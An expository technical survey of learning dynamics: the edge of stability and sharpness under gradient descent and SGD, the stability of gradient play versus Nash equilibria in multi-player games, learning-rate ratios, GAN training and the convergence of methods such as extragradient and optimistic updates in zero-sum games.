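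Other researchers have looked for a differential equation that describes the edge of stability, since gradient flow continues into sharper regions. Regis and Chewi track the midpoint of two consecutive iterates and the spread between them. Their model recovers the threshold 2/η and is as accurate as an earlier model, Central Flow, on several neural networks. They focus on the later, smoother part of the edge of stability and consider the first large loss spikes hard for any continuous model to capture. *Edge Flow* (2026) presents a model that does reproduce loss spikes, as well as the oscillation of the sharpness.

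None of these accounts explains why sharpness rises. The survey *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that proofs of progressive sharpening exist only for simplified models. The best recent evidence is experimental. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), Lee and Lee trained the same networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers and a wide range of step sizes, using batches of 4,096 images and 200,000 steps per run. They rescaled each step size by the factor by which the optimiser amplifies a constant gradient.

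After this rescaling, the sharpness curves of the different optimisers nearly coincided until they approached the edge of stability. The shape of the common curve depended on the network. The sharpness fell during training at low step sizes and rose only at higher ones. Lee and Lee conclude that the network and the task determine the sharpening, while the optimiser determines the level at which it stops. That level isn't fully understood. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports systematic gaps between the predicted and observed thresholds, which differ across optimisers, and proposes a correction that removes most of them.

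### What mini-batch noise changes

Almost everyone trains with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples. The stability of a minimum then depends on the curvature of each batch's loss as well as that of the average loss. At an interpolating minimum, where every example's loss is at its own minimum, the noise from sampling batches vanishes. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) shows that SGD converges to such minima below a certain step size. At other minima the noise persists, and SGD keeps moving around them.

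Whether a minimum is stable under SGD can depend on the definition of stability. Suppose a model has one parameter and two training examples, whose quadratic losses share a minimum and have curvatures 1 and 3, and let η = 0.9. Full-batch gradient descent uses the average curvature, 2, and multiplies the error by −0.8 at each step, so the minimum is stable. SGD with one example per step multiplies the error by 0.1 or −1.7 with equal probability. The average of the squared multipliers is 1.45, so the expected squared error grows at every step. But the average logarithm of their absolute values is about −0.89, so in a typical run the error shrinks quickly. The expected squared error grows because of rare runs with many steps on the example with curvature 3.

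The average logarithm is a Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which small errors grow. *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning* (2024) proves that the sign of such an exponent determines whether SGD can accumulate at a given global minimum. Mulayoff and Stich study averages over runs instead. They show that, once higher-order terms matter, SGD can diverge in expectation even if only one batch is unstable, and that it is stable in expectation if every batch is linearly stable. Divergence in expectation can come from rare runs, so it doesn't mean that most runs diverge.

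Noise also lowers the sharpness at which training levels off. Cohen and colleagues had already observed that smaller batches lead to lower sharpness, and Liao and colleagues derive the size of the effect from the self-stabilisation equations. Gradient noise with variance σ² along the sharpest direction adds η²σ² to the mean of a² at every step. To keep the oscillation at the size that balances progressive sharpening, a² = 2α/β on average, the factor (1 + ηb)² must be slightly below 1. Solving for b gives a sharpness of about

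2/η − ηβσ²/(4α).

If doubling the batch size halves the noise variance and leaves α and β unchanged, it halves the gap. With the full batch, the gap disappears. The derivation approximates the oscillation and the sharpness as independent, but Liao and colleagues report that the formula agrees with measurements on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Under SGD, the average curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient settles at 2/η. Earlier work calls this quantity Batch Sharpness. The ordinary sharpness can therefore be well below 2/η while training is already at the edge of stability.

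## When each player follows its own gradient, are the stable points Nash equilibria?

Gradient descent on a single loss avoids strict saddles from almost every starting point, so it usually settles where no small change would lower the loss. This no longer follows when several learners each descend their own loss. A joint state can attract the learners even when one of them is making its worst choice given what the others do, and a Nash equilibrium can repel them.

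### Gradient play and the game Jacobian

In gradient play, every player moves along the negative gradient of its own cost with respect to its own variables. If player 1 controls x and has cost f₁, and player 2 controls y and has cost f₂, the rule in continuous time is

x′ = −∂f₁/∂x, y′ = −∂f₂/∂y.

In discrete time, each player subtracts η times its own gradient at every step. In a zero-sum game, f₂ = −f₁, so player 1 descends f₁ while player 2 ascends it, and gradient play becomes gradient descent-ascent. The equilibria of gradient play are the states where every player's own gradient is zero.

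The game Jacobian J is the Jacobian of the vector of the players' own-cost gradients. Gradient play follows the negative of that vector, so a small deviation u from an equilibrium changes at the rate −Ju, and the signs in the eigenvalue test flip. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part, and unstable if any has a negative real part. With two variables, the first condition means the trace and determinant of J are both positive.

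With a single player, J is the Hessian of the loss, which is symmetric. With two players, the upper right entry of J is ∂²f₁/∂x∂y and the lower left entry is ∂²f₂/∂x∂y. Because f₁ and f₂ are different functions, these entries usually differ, so J is usually not symmetric. It can then have complex eigenvalues, and there may be no single loss that decreases along a trajectory.

Gradient play can reproduce any differential equation. Each variable gets its own player, whose cost is minus the integral of the variable's rate of change with respect to that variable. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) mention two famous cases in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*. The Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a cycle, is gradient play with two players, and the chaotic Lorenz system is gradient play with three.

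Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues point out in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that a player's own cost can rise while the player follows its gradient. For example, if the costs are f₁ = x²/2 + xy/2 and f₂ = y²/2 + xy/2, play starting from x = 2 and y = −1 converges to the origin, and player 2's cost rises from −0.5 to 0. The xy/2 term initially lowers player 2's cost, but this benefit disappears as player 1 moves x towards 0.

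If all players use the same step size η, a deviation along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ shrinks when

η < 2 Re(λ) / |λ|².

For a real eigenvalue, this threshold is 2/λ, the same as for gradient descent. Adding an imaginary part increases |λ| and lowers the threshold, so players whose joint motion rotates need smaller steps than a single learner with the same rate of attraction.

### Three small games

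A state is a local Nash equilibrium if no player can lower its cost by a small change to its own variables. The standard test is whether the state is a differential Nash equilibrium, which requires that every player's own gradient is zero and that the Hessian of every player's cost with respect to its own variables is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. Mazumdar and colleagues cite a result that in almost all smooth games every local Nash equilibrium passes this test. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) notes that when payoffs are not concave in each player's own action, a state can satisfy the gradient condition without being a local Nash equilibrium.

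The players' own Hessians are the diagonal blocks of J. Whether a state is a differential Nash equilibrium therefore depends only on those blocks, but its stability depends on the whole matrix. Quadratic costs show how the two can disagree. Let

f₁ = ax²/2 + bxy, f₂ = dy²/2 + cxy.

J then has rows (a, b) and (c, d) at every state. The origin is a differential Nash equilibrium if a and d are positive, and it is asymptotically stable if a + d > 0 and ad > bc.

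In the first game, called the saddle game below, J has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). The origin is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who moves away from it alone raises its own cost by half the square of the move. But the eigenvalues of J are 3 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle. Starting from x = 0.01 and y = 0, the players reach roughly x = 0.74 and y = −0.74 after five units of time. Both gain from this, which a Nash equilibrium allows because it rules out only gains from moving alone. Along the line y = −x, each player's cost is −1.5x².

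The second game is zero-sum. Player 1 minimises x² + 3xy + y²/2 and player 2 maximises it, so J has rows (2, 3) and (−3, −1). With x fixed at 0, player 2's payoff is y²/2, which is lowest at y = 0. Player 2 would therefore gain by moving in either direction, so the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. But J has trace 1, determinant 7 and eigenvalues of about 0.5 ± 2.6i, so under gradient play the origin is asymptotically stable in continuous time, and in discrete time for every step size below 1/7.

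In this game, which we can call the trap game, player 1's reaction keeps player 2 at the origin. If y becomes slightly positive, player 2's gradient pushes it further up, but player 1 responds by making x negative. Player 1's best reply is x = −1.5y, which makes y change at the rate 3x + y = −3.5y, back towards 0. If player 1 reacted too weakly, with a coefficient below √2 (about 1.41) instead of 3 in the cost, the determinant would be negative and the origin would be a saddle.

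In the third game, J has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The origin is a Nash equilibrium and asymptotically stable. This is the same game as in the example above, where player 2 ends up worse off, so stability does not determine whether a player benefits from moving to the equilibrium.

Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, explain the pattern by splitting the interaction into two parts. Let p = (b + c)/2 and z = (c − b)/2. The determinant of J is then

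ad − p² + z².

The shared part p reduces the determinant and can turn a Nash equilibrium into a saddle. The part z, where the players' interests conflict, increases the determinant and can stabilise a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. The saddle game has p = 2 and z = 0, and the trap game has p = 0 and z = −3.

### Zero-sum games and potential games

Mazumdar and colleagues ask whether every stable point of gradient play is a Nash equilibrium of the game, and whether every Nash equilibrium is a stable point. The answers depend on the class of game. Here "stable" means that every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part, and "Nash equilibrium" means a differential Nash equilibrium.

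| Class of game | Is every stable point a Nash equilibrium? | Is every Nash equilibrium stable? |
|---|---|---|
| General | No | No |
| Zero-sum, two players | No | Yes |
| Potential | Yes | No |

In a zero-sum game the off-diagonal blocks of J are B and −Bᵀ, so they cancel in the product uᵀJu. Only the terms from each player's own curvature remain, and at a differential Nash equilibrium their sum is positive for every nonzero deviation u. The squared distance to the equilibrium changes at the rate −2uᵀJu, apart from smaller terms, so it falls along every nearby trajectory. The converse fails in the trap game, where a stable point is not a Nash equilibrium.

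A potential game has a single function φ whose derivative with respect to each player's variables equals the derivative of that player's own cost. On a space without holes, such a function exists exactly when J is symmetric everywhere. Gradient play is then gradient flow on φ, even if the players don't know that φ exists. At a stable point, J is positive definite, so its diagonal blocks are too, and the point is a Nash equilibrium.

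The saddle game is a potential game with φ = x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2. The origin is a Nash equilibrium because φ rises from it along both axes, but it is not a minimum of φ because φ falls along the line y = −x. The saddle-avoidance argument therefore implies that the players converge to the origin from almost no starting point. Mazumdar and colleagues extend this argument to players with different step sizes and to noisy gradients.

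Missing such an equilibrium is not necessarily a failure, because in a potential game, players who start at random and converge end up, under mild conditions, at a different Nash equilibrium that is a local minimum of φ. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) applies a similar argument to the worst Nash equilibrium of a potential game, which economists compare with the best possible outcome to measure how much selfish play worsens the outcome. It finds this equilibrium unstable under any dynamics for which φ is a strict Lyapunov function, even when the Jacobian is zero and linearisation does not help.

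Even in a general game, a differential Nash equilibrium cannot repel in every direction. Each player's own Hessian has a positive trace, and the trace of J is the sum of these traces, so at least one eigenvalue of J has a positive real part. Such an equilibrium is therefore typically either asymptotically stable or a strict saddle.

### How often is a Nash equilibrium a saddle?

Mazumdar and colleagues looked for saddles in linear-quadratic games, a standard test case for reinforcement learning with several agents. Two players jointly steer a system whose state z is a pair of numbers. At each step,

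z(t+1) = A z(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t),

where uᵢ is player i's control input. Each player picks a linear policy uᵢ = −Kᵢz and pays a quadratic cost for the state and for its own input, added up over all future steps. With a linear policy, gradient play on the entries of K₁ and K₂ is a form of policy gradient, the common reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy along the gradient of its expected reward.

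They drew the four entries of A at random between 0 and 1, with 1,000 draws for each setting of the cost parameters, and repeated the experiment ten times. One series varied the penalty on player 2's input, and another varied the weight player 2 places on the second component of the state. For each game they computed a global Nash equilibrium with a separate numerical method, then checked the eigenvalues of J there. Depending on the setting, the equilibrium was a strict saddle in about 5% to 25% of games.

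In those games, policy gradient from a random start almost surely misses the equilibrium they computed. When one player controls a system of this kind alone, policy gradient does find the optimum. The percentages apply to this family of small games with fixed B₁ and B₂, and come from eigenvalues rather than training runs. Mazumdar and colleagues expect saddles to be very common with more complicated costs and policies, but the experiment doesn't test that.

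### Different learning speeds

Learning rates can change which states are stable, but not which are Nash equilibria. Let r be player 2's step size divided by player 1's. In the continuous-time limit, using different step sizes multiplies player 2's rows of J by r. In the trap game, the matrix then has rows (2, 3) and (−3r, −r), with trace 2 − r and determinant 7r. The origin loses stability once player 2 learns more than twice as fast as player 1, because player 1 then reacts too slowly to push player 2 back.

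For two players with one variable each, let r be player 2's learning rate divided by player 1's. Chasnov and colleagues show that a differential Nash equilibrium that is stable at one ratio is stable at every ratio, because the trace a + rd stays positive and the determinant r(ad − bc) never changes sign. A stable point that is not a Nash equilibrium always loses stability at some ratio. An unstable point that is not a Nash equilibrium can also become stable when the ratio changes. If J has rows (1, 3) and (−3, −2), the origin is player 2's worst point and is unstable at equal speeds, but it becomes stable when player 2 learns less than half as fast as player 1.

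The robustness of stable Nash equilibria does not extend to players with several variables. Suppose player 1 controls x₁ and x₂, player 2 controls y, and their costs are

f₁ = 2x₁² + x₂²/2 + 3x₁y + x₂y, f₂ = y²/2 + 3x₁y − 3x₂y.

Each player is at its own strict minimum at the origin. The origin is stable when both players learn at the same speed, but becomes unstable if player 2 learns more than twice as fast as player 1.

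In a second part under the same title, Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) prove that this cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, where a differential Nash equilibrium is stable at every ratio. In potential games, unequal learning rates never change which points are stable, because they multiply the gradient of φ by a positive diagonal matrix, as with a single loss. The paper's statement that Nash equilibria of potential games are in general not robust to learning rates is therefore true only in the sense that some of them are unstable at every ratio.

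Convergence can also be faster when the players learn at different speeds. In a zero-sum example where rotation dominates, the second part reports the fastest convergence when the maximising player's step size is about 28 times the minimising player's.

### Fast followers and minmax points

Fiez and Ratliff analyzed zero-sum games in which one player learns much faster than the other. Their result involves strict local minmax points, which are defined as if player 1 moved first. At such a point, y is a strict local maximum of f given x, and x is a strict local minimum of f when player 2 gives its best reply to each nearby x. Every differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is a strict local minmax point, but the converse is false. For example, if f = −x² + 3xy − y²/2, player 2's best reply is y = 3x, and f becomes 3.5x², so the origin is a strict local minmax point. It is not a Nash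 equilibrium, because with y fixed at 0, player 1 can lower f by moving away from x = 0.

For that cost, J has rows (−2, 3) and (−3r, r), so the origin is unstable for r < 2 and stable for r > 2. More generally, Fiez and Ratliff (2020) prove in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that, apart from degenerate cases, a critical point is stable for all ratios above some finite value if and only if it is a strict local minmax point, and any other point that is stable at equal speeds becomes unstable above some finite ratio.

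This happens because the eigenvalues separate into two groups as r grows. One group approaches the eigenvalues of the curvature that player 1 faces after player 2 has replied. The other grows in proportion to r, with signs that depend on whether player 2 is at a maximum. Both groups have positive real parts exactly when the point is a strict local minmax point.

Earlier work had shown this only in the limit of infinite r. Fiez and Ratliff also show how to compute the exact threshold from the second derivatives at a point. In one of their examples, a polynomial game has two Nash equilibria and a third critical point that is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a strict local minmax point. The third point is stable when the players learn at equal speeds, but not when the ratio of their speeds is above 2.

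A large ratio therefore keeps only the points that make sense when the slow player leads, and these need not be Nash equilibria. The origin of the trap game also makes sense in this way, but with the roles reversed. If player 2 moves first and player 1 replies with x = −1.5y, player 2's cost is 1.75y², which is lowest at y = 0. The origin is stable as long as player 2 is slow enough to act as the leader.

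Chasnov and colleagues noticed in their convergence analysis that the slower player generally ends up with a lower cost when the players learn at unequal rates than when they learn at equal rates from the same starting point. They suggest that learning more slowly may be an advantage.

The threshold depends on the critical point, and we don't know in advance which one the players will approach. A large ratio also requires player 1 to take small steps, because some eigenvalues grow with r, which lowers player 1's largest stable step size.

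### Measurements in generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks with opposing aims. The generator produces artificial images or other data, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real examples. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) analyses this training as a dynamical system, using the eigenvalues of the update's Jacobian at an equilibrium. The analysis requires assumptions about where training ends, and it leaves open whether real networks satisfy them.

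Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied the points that GAN training reaches. They trained GANs with two common pairs of losses on a mixture of two bell curves, handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10. At the best-performing parameters, they computed the largest-magnitude eigenvalues of J and of each network's own Hessian.

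Most of the endpoints appeared stable, because the eigenvalues Berard and colleagues computed had positive real parts. Many eigenvalues also had large imaginary parts, so the networks' joint motion rotates around these points. But the generator was never at a minimum of its own loss. Its Hessian had clearly negative eigenvalues, so it was at a saddle. With one of the two losses on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was at a saddle too. The networks still produced good samples, and Berard and colleagues question whether a good generator needs a Nash equilibrium.

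They compare the situation to a ball on a saddle-shaped surface. The ball rolls off a fixed saddle, but rotating the saddle fast enough keeps it near the centre. Some devices trap ions with electric fields in the same way. In a GAN, the discriminator's reaction turns the generator's loss surface before the generator can slide down it. The trap game works similarly.

The evidence that the endpoints are not Nash equilibria is stronger than the evidence that they are stable. One clearly negative eigenvalue of a player's Hessian is enough to rule out a nearby differential Nash equilibrium. Stability requires every eigenvalue of J to have a positive real part, which the largest few eigenvalues cannot establish. One endpoint had eigenvalues with negative real parts, and it performed about as well as the others. Berard and colleagues also trained with an adaptive optimiser and different learning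 rates for the two networks, so the stability of the training process depends on more than J.

Later theory makes the dependence on training settings more explicit. For a simplified GAN, *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) derives the eigenvalues of the update exactly in terms of the step sizes and the kernel width, which sets how far each data point's influence reaches. Fiez and Ratliff trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of face photographs, and found that a suitable ratio of learning rates improved the results. The best ratio depended on how strongly they penalised the discriminator's gradients.

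### Rosen's condition

Some games guarantee that gradient play reaches a Nash equilibrium. The best-known condition dates from 1965 and is due to Rosen. Suppose each player's cost is convex in its own variables, and the allowed choices form a closed, bounded and convex set. Write xᵢ for player i's variables and ∇ᵢfᵢ for its own gradient. Rosen's condition requires positive weights wᵢ, one per player, such that for any two different states x and z

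Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − zᵢ) · (∇ᵢfᵢ(x) − ∇ᵢfᵢ(z)) > 0.

The game then has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and gradient play converges to it from every start when player i's speed is proportional to wᵢ, as *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) recounts. Under the same condition, the paper proves that its own learning rule converges with probability 1. With equal weights, the condition is called strict monotonicity.

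A Lyapunov function proves the convergence. Let x* be the Nash equilibrium, and suppose for simplicity that it is not at the edge of the allowed set, so that every player's own gradient is zero there. Let

V = ½ Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|².

Under gradient play with equal speeds, V changes at the rate −Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ*) · ∇ᵢfᵢ(x). Rosen's condition with z = x* makes this rate negative everywhere except at x*. If all weights are equal, V is proportional to the squared distance to the equilibrium, so the distance always falls.

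The same proof works when player i learns at its own speed rᵢ, with wᵢ/rᵢ in place of wᵢ. Rosen's condition therefore guarantees convergence at every ratio of learning rates. The three-variable game above cannot satisfy the condition for any weights, because its equilibrium becomes unstable when player 2 learns fast enough.

Rosen's condition holds if WJ + JᵀW is positive definite at every state, where W is the diagonal matrix of the weights. With equal weights, this means that the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, is positive definite. The third game satisfies this because its J is symmetric with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. A zero-sum game satisfies it if its cost has positive curvature in player 1's variables and negative curvature in player 2's at every state. *A Passivity-Based Approach to Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Networks* (2017) shows that if the sum in Rosen's condition, with equal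 weights, is at least μ|x − z|² for some μ > 0, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt).

### Variational stability

The Lyapunov argument compares each state only with the equilibrium, so it needs less than Rosen's condition. Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*, call x* variationally stable if

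Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*) · ∇ᵢfᵢ(x) > 0

for every state x near x* other than x* itself. The squared distance to x* then falls along every trajectory that starts close enough. If the inequality holds at every state, x* is the only Nash equilibrium and attracts every start. Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove that learners with noisy gradients also converge, with high probability from nearby starts in the local case and with probability 1 in the global case.

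A variationally stable point is always a local Nash equilibrium. If only player i moves away from x*, all other terms of the sum in the definition are zero, so player i's cost rises in every direction. The definition therefore excludes stable points that are not Nash equilibria, such as the origin of the trap game.

A Nash equilibrium is variationally stable, at least locally, if the symmetric part of J is positive definite there, as *Distributed stochastic optimization via matrix exponential learning* (2016) shows for payoffs. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) illustrates gradient dynamics in a market with a contest between two bidders for a prize worth 1. Each bidder pays its bid and wins with probability equal to its squared bid divided by the sum of both squared bids. At the Nash equilibrium, both bid ½, and a small change in one bid does not affect the other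 bidder's gradient. J is therefore a positive multiple of the identity, so the equilibrium is variationally stable. This holds only locally, because a bidder's cost is concave in its own bid when that bid is much lower than its rival's.

A differential Nash equilibrium can be stable under gradient play without being variationally stable, although Mazumdar and colleagues state that the two properties are equivalent for such equilibria in smooth games. Let J have rows (1, 3) and (0, 1). The origin is a stable differential Nash equilibrium, since both eigenvalues are 1 and each player is at its own minimum, but from x = 1 and y = −1 the state at first moves away from the origin. With weights 1 and 9, V does decrease. Such weights always exist at a stable differential Nash equilibrium when there are two players with one variable each, but they may not exist when players have several variables,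 as the three-variable game shows. The Lyapunov equation still gives a quadratic Lyapunov function for that game, but the function has to contain products of different players' variables.

### Where the conditions hold

*Equilibria of Fully Decentralized Learning in Networked Systems* (2023) studies games in which each player controls one part of a network, and finds that Rosen's condition generally fails. In extensive numerical tests, the condition always held when the system's matrix was symmetric and diagonally dominant, with negative diagonal entries. The paper conjectures that such games have a unique Nash equilibrium and proves this for two players.

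*Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) adds a regularising term to the players' payoffs in a class of coordination games. When the modified game is smooth, gradient play converges to its unique Nash equilibrium. That point is only an approximate equilibrium of the original game, meaning that no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating.

*Small-Gain Nash* (2025) replaces the full matrix J with a lower bound on each player's own curvature and upper bounds on how strongly the players affect one another. If the curvatures outweigh the interactions after suitable weighting, gradient play converges. These bounds are easier to obtain than J, but they ignore the sign of the interaction. For example, the J with rows (1, 3) and (−3, 1) satisfies Rosen's condition, but no test based only on these bounds can accept it, because the test would also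 have to accept the J with rows (1, 3) and (3, 1), where the origin is a strict saddle.

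## Why do learners circle in zero-sum games, and what makes them converge?

Every differential Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is stable under gradient play, because each player's cost curves upwards in their own choice around it. Many zero-sum games lack this curvature. In the simplest, player 1 chooses a number x to minimise xy, and player 2 chooses a number y to maximise it. Matching pennies has the same form, with x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, where p and q are the players' probabilities of showing heads.

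The only Nash equilibrium is the origin. When y is 0, player 1's cost is 0 whatever x is, so nothing draws player 1 back to x = 0, and player 2 is in the same position. Gradient play follows

x′ = −y, y′ = x.

These are the equations of the undamped oscillator, run in the opposite direction. As with the oscillator, x² + y² is constant, and the players circle the origin once every 6.3 units of time. The origin is neutrally stable. The game Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and eigenvalues ±i. Unequal learning speeds do not make the players converge. If player 2 learns r times as fast as player 1, then rx² + y² stays constant, and the circles become ellipses.

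Neutral stability seldom survives a change in the rule, and taking steps of finite size is such a change.

### Finite steps spiral outwards

With step size η, the players move from (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx). The step points along the tangent of the circle, so it ends outside the circle. The new squared distance is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

and each update multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1 that is only half a percent per step, but over 1,000 steps the distance grows about 145-fold. Smaller steps slow the spiral. With η = 0.01, 10,000 steps cover the same stretch of continuous time, and the distance grows by 65%. No schedule of step sizes brings the players closer, however, because the factor always exceeds 1.

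The growth occurs because the players move simultaneously. If player 2 instead responds to player 1's new x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. For η below 2 its level sets are ellipses, so the players circle the origin without converging to it or spiralling outward.

### Looking one step ahead

The extragradient method, which dates from 1976, takes a trial step, measures the gradients there, and then applies those gradients from the original point. On xy, the trial step leads to (x − ηy, y + ηx). The real step is then

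x → x − η(y + ηx) = (1 − η²)x − ηy,
y → y + η(x − ηy) = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

Compared with the plain update, each variable has an extra term, −η²x or −η²y, that pulls it towards the origin. Each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 whenever η is between 0 and 1. At η = 0.1 this factor is 0.9901, and 1,000 steps shrink the distance to about 0.7% of its starting value. The pull comes from the finite step size and fades as η shrinks.

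Each extragradient step needs two gradient computations. Optimistic updates save one of them by using the gradient from the previous trial point to take the next trial step, as Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, explain. Write z for the joint state (x, y) and F(z) for the vector of own-cost gradients. Eliminating the intermediate states from this recipe leaves a rule for the trial points alone:

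zₙ₊₁ = zₙ − 2ηF(zₙ) + ηF(zₙ₋₁).

Optimistic gradient descent-ascent doubles the latest gradient and subtracts the previous one, which amounts to guessing that the gradient will keep changing as it just did. On xy with η below ½, each step multiplies the squared size of the slowest-shrinking part of the error by (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2. At η = 0.1 this factor is 0.9899, almost the same as for extragradient, which computes twice as many gradients per step. Its step size must stay below 1/√3, or about 0.58, while extragradient allows any step size below 1.

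### A penalty works like friction

Another repair changes the game. Add μx²/2 to player 1's cost and μy²/2 to player 2's. The game Jacobian becomes the matrix with rows (μ, 1) and (−1, μ), with eigenvalues μ ± i, so the origin is asymptotically stable in continuous time. In discrete time the squared distance changes by the factor (1 − ημ)² + η² per step, which is below 1 exactly when

η < 2μ/(1 + μ²).

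At η = 0.1, the penalty must therefore exceed about 0.05. With μ = η, the update is the same as the extragradient step above, because player 1 again subtracts η(y + ηx).

The two methods agree here only because the penalty pulls towards 0 and the equilibrium is at 0. If player 1 instead minimises (x − 1)(y − 1), the Nash equilibrium is (1, 1). Extragradient still converges to (1, 1), where all gradients vanish. A penalty with μ = 0.1 moves the resting point to about (1.09, 0.89), which is 0.14 from the equilibrium. This distance is nearly proportional to μ, so a weaker penalty gives a more accurate answer. But with the best step size for plain gradient play, halving μ roughly quadruples the number of steps needed.

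| Rule on xy with η = 0.1 | Distance after 1,000 steps, relative to the start | Condition for asymptotic stability | Gradients per player and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient play | 145 | never | 1 |
| Alternating gradient play | within about 5% of 1 | never | 1 |
| Extragradient | 0.007 | η < 1 | 2 |
| Optimistic | 0.006 | η < 0.58 | 1 |
| Penalty with μ = 0.1 | 0.007 | η < 0.198 | 1 |

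Without the penalty, differentiating x′ = −y gives x″ = −x, the equation of a frictionless spring. With the penalty, the equation becomes x″ = −2μx′ − (1 + μ²)x, where −2μx′ is exactly a friction force. *Convergence of gradient descent-ascent analyzed as a Newtonian dynamical system with dissipation* (Seung, 2019; written in 2007) extends the analogy to a general payoff S that player 1 minimises and player 2 maximises. The energy is half the squared speed of the joint state, minus rS for some constant r. If, at every state, the curvature of S is above r in all of player 1's directions and below r in all of player 2's, the energy falls as long as the players are moving. Every bounded trajectory then converges to an equilibrium, provided the equilibria are isolated.

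For xy both curvatures are zero, so no r works. The condition only compares the players' curvatures, so it doesn't guarantee that a resting point is a Nash equilibrium. The trap game in the previous section meets the condition, with curvature 2 for x and 1 for y, but its resting point is not a Nash equilibrium.

Letting the centre of a penalty move can remove its bias. Suppose each player is pulled with strength μ = 0.1 towards a reference that follows the player at rate ρ = 0.01. At rest the reference coincides with the player, so the pull vanishes and the Nash equilibrium does not move. On xy the circling dies out roughly as fast as e^(−0.1t), which leaves the players about a tenth as far from the equilibrium as their references. Players and references then approach the equilibrium together at about e^(−0.01t). This is ten times slower than with a fixed penalty, but the players converge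 to the Nash equilibrium without bias.

Some game-playing systems are trained by pulling the policy towards a reference policy. DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, used a periodically renewed snapshot of its own policy as the reference. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, replaces the snapshot with a running average and proves local convergence for matrix games. A snapshot renewed every K updates is K/2 updates old on average and K updates old just before renewal, whereas an exponential average has a constant lag. When Savcı trained neural networks by self-play with an average lag of about 100 updates, the snapshot method collapsed to an easily exploited policy in 10 of 40 runs and the running average in none. Over the full range of settings, however, the collapse rates were statistically indistinguishable. In larger matrix games, too strong a pull can make the policy and its average converge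 to each other before they reach an equilibrium. *EMAgnet* (2026) pulls towards a moving average of the network's parameters to steady policy-gradient self-play in large games with hidden information.

### Generative adversarial networks

The bilinear game became prominent in machine learning because it explained why generative adversarial networks, the leading way to generate images around 2018, often failed to settle during training. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Lars Mescheder, Andreas Geiger and Sebastian Nowozin reduced the problem to two parameters. All the real data sit at 0, the generator produces a single point θ, and the discriminator is the straight line D(x) = ψx. The generator minimises f(θψ) plus a constant, and the discriminator maximises it, where f is a smooth function that depends on the choice of loss.

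Both gradients contain the same factor f′(θψ), so their contributions to the change in θ² + ψ² cancel, and that quantity is constant in continuous time. For the original loss, f′(0) = ½, and each simultaneous step near the origin multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η²/4). The paper also gives an intuitive account. While the generator is to one side of the data, the discriminator's slope grows and pushes it back. The slope is therefore steepest when the generator reaches the data, and it pushes the generator out the other side. Even when the generator matches the data perfectly, nothing in the discriminator's loss flattens the slope.

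The R1 penalty adds the missing damping. It increases the discriminator's loss by γ/2 times the average squared slope of the discriminator at the real data points, which in the example is γψ²/2. The eigenvalues of the dynamics become −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²), and their real parts are negative for every γ > 0. Damping one player is enough, just as friction in a pendulum acts only on the speed. For the original GAN loss, γ = 1 removes the rotation. The penalty does not move the equilibrium, because the discriminator's slope at the data is already zero there.

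Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin then proved that training with this penalty, R1, converges locally for general networks and small steps, even when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, as images may. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly. In their experiments on the thousand categories of ImageNet and on 1,024 by 1,024 pixel face images, unpenalised training soon produced only a few kinds of image, while training with R1 remained stable. The small example is not always a reliable guide, since it predicts that another popular penalty, WGAN-GP, fails to converge, although others had used it successfully.

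### Average play and last play

Although the players circle the equilibrium, their average position converges to it. In continuous time, the average over a full circle is exactly the equilibrium, and the average up to time T lies within 2/T of it, as a fraction of the circle's radius. With finite steps, the players spiral outward, so the step size η has to suit the length of the run. After 1,000 steps with η = 1/√1000, the players are 1.65 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started, but their average position is at most 0.084 times as far. With η = 0.1, they spiral outward so quickly that after 1,000 steps even the average is 1.45 times as far from the equilibrium as the starting point.

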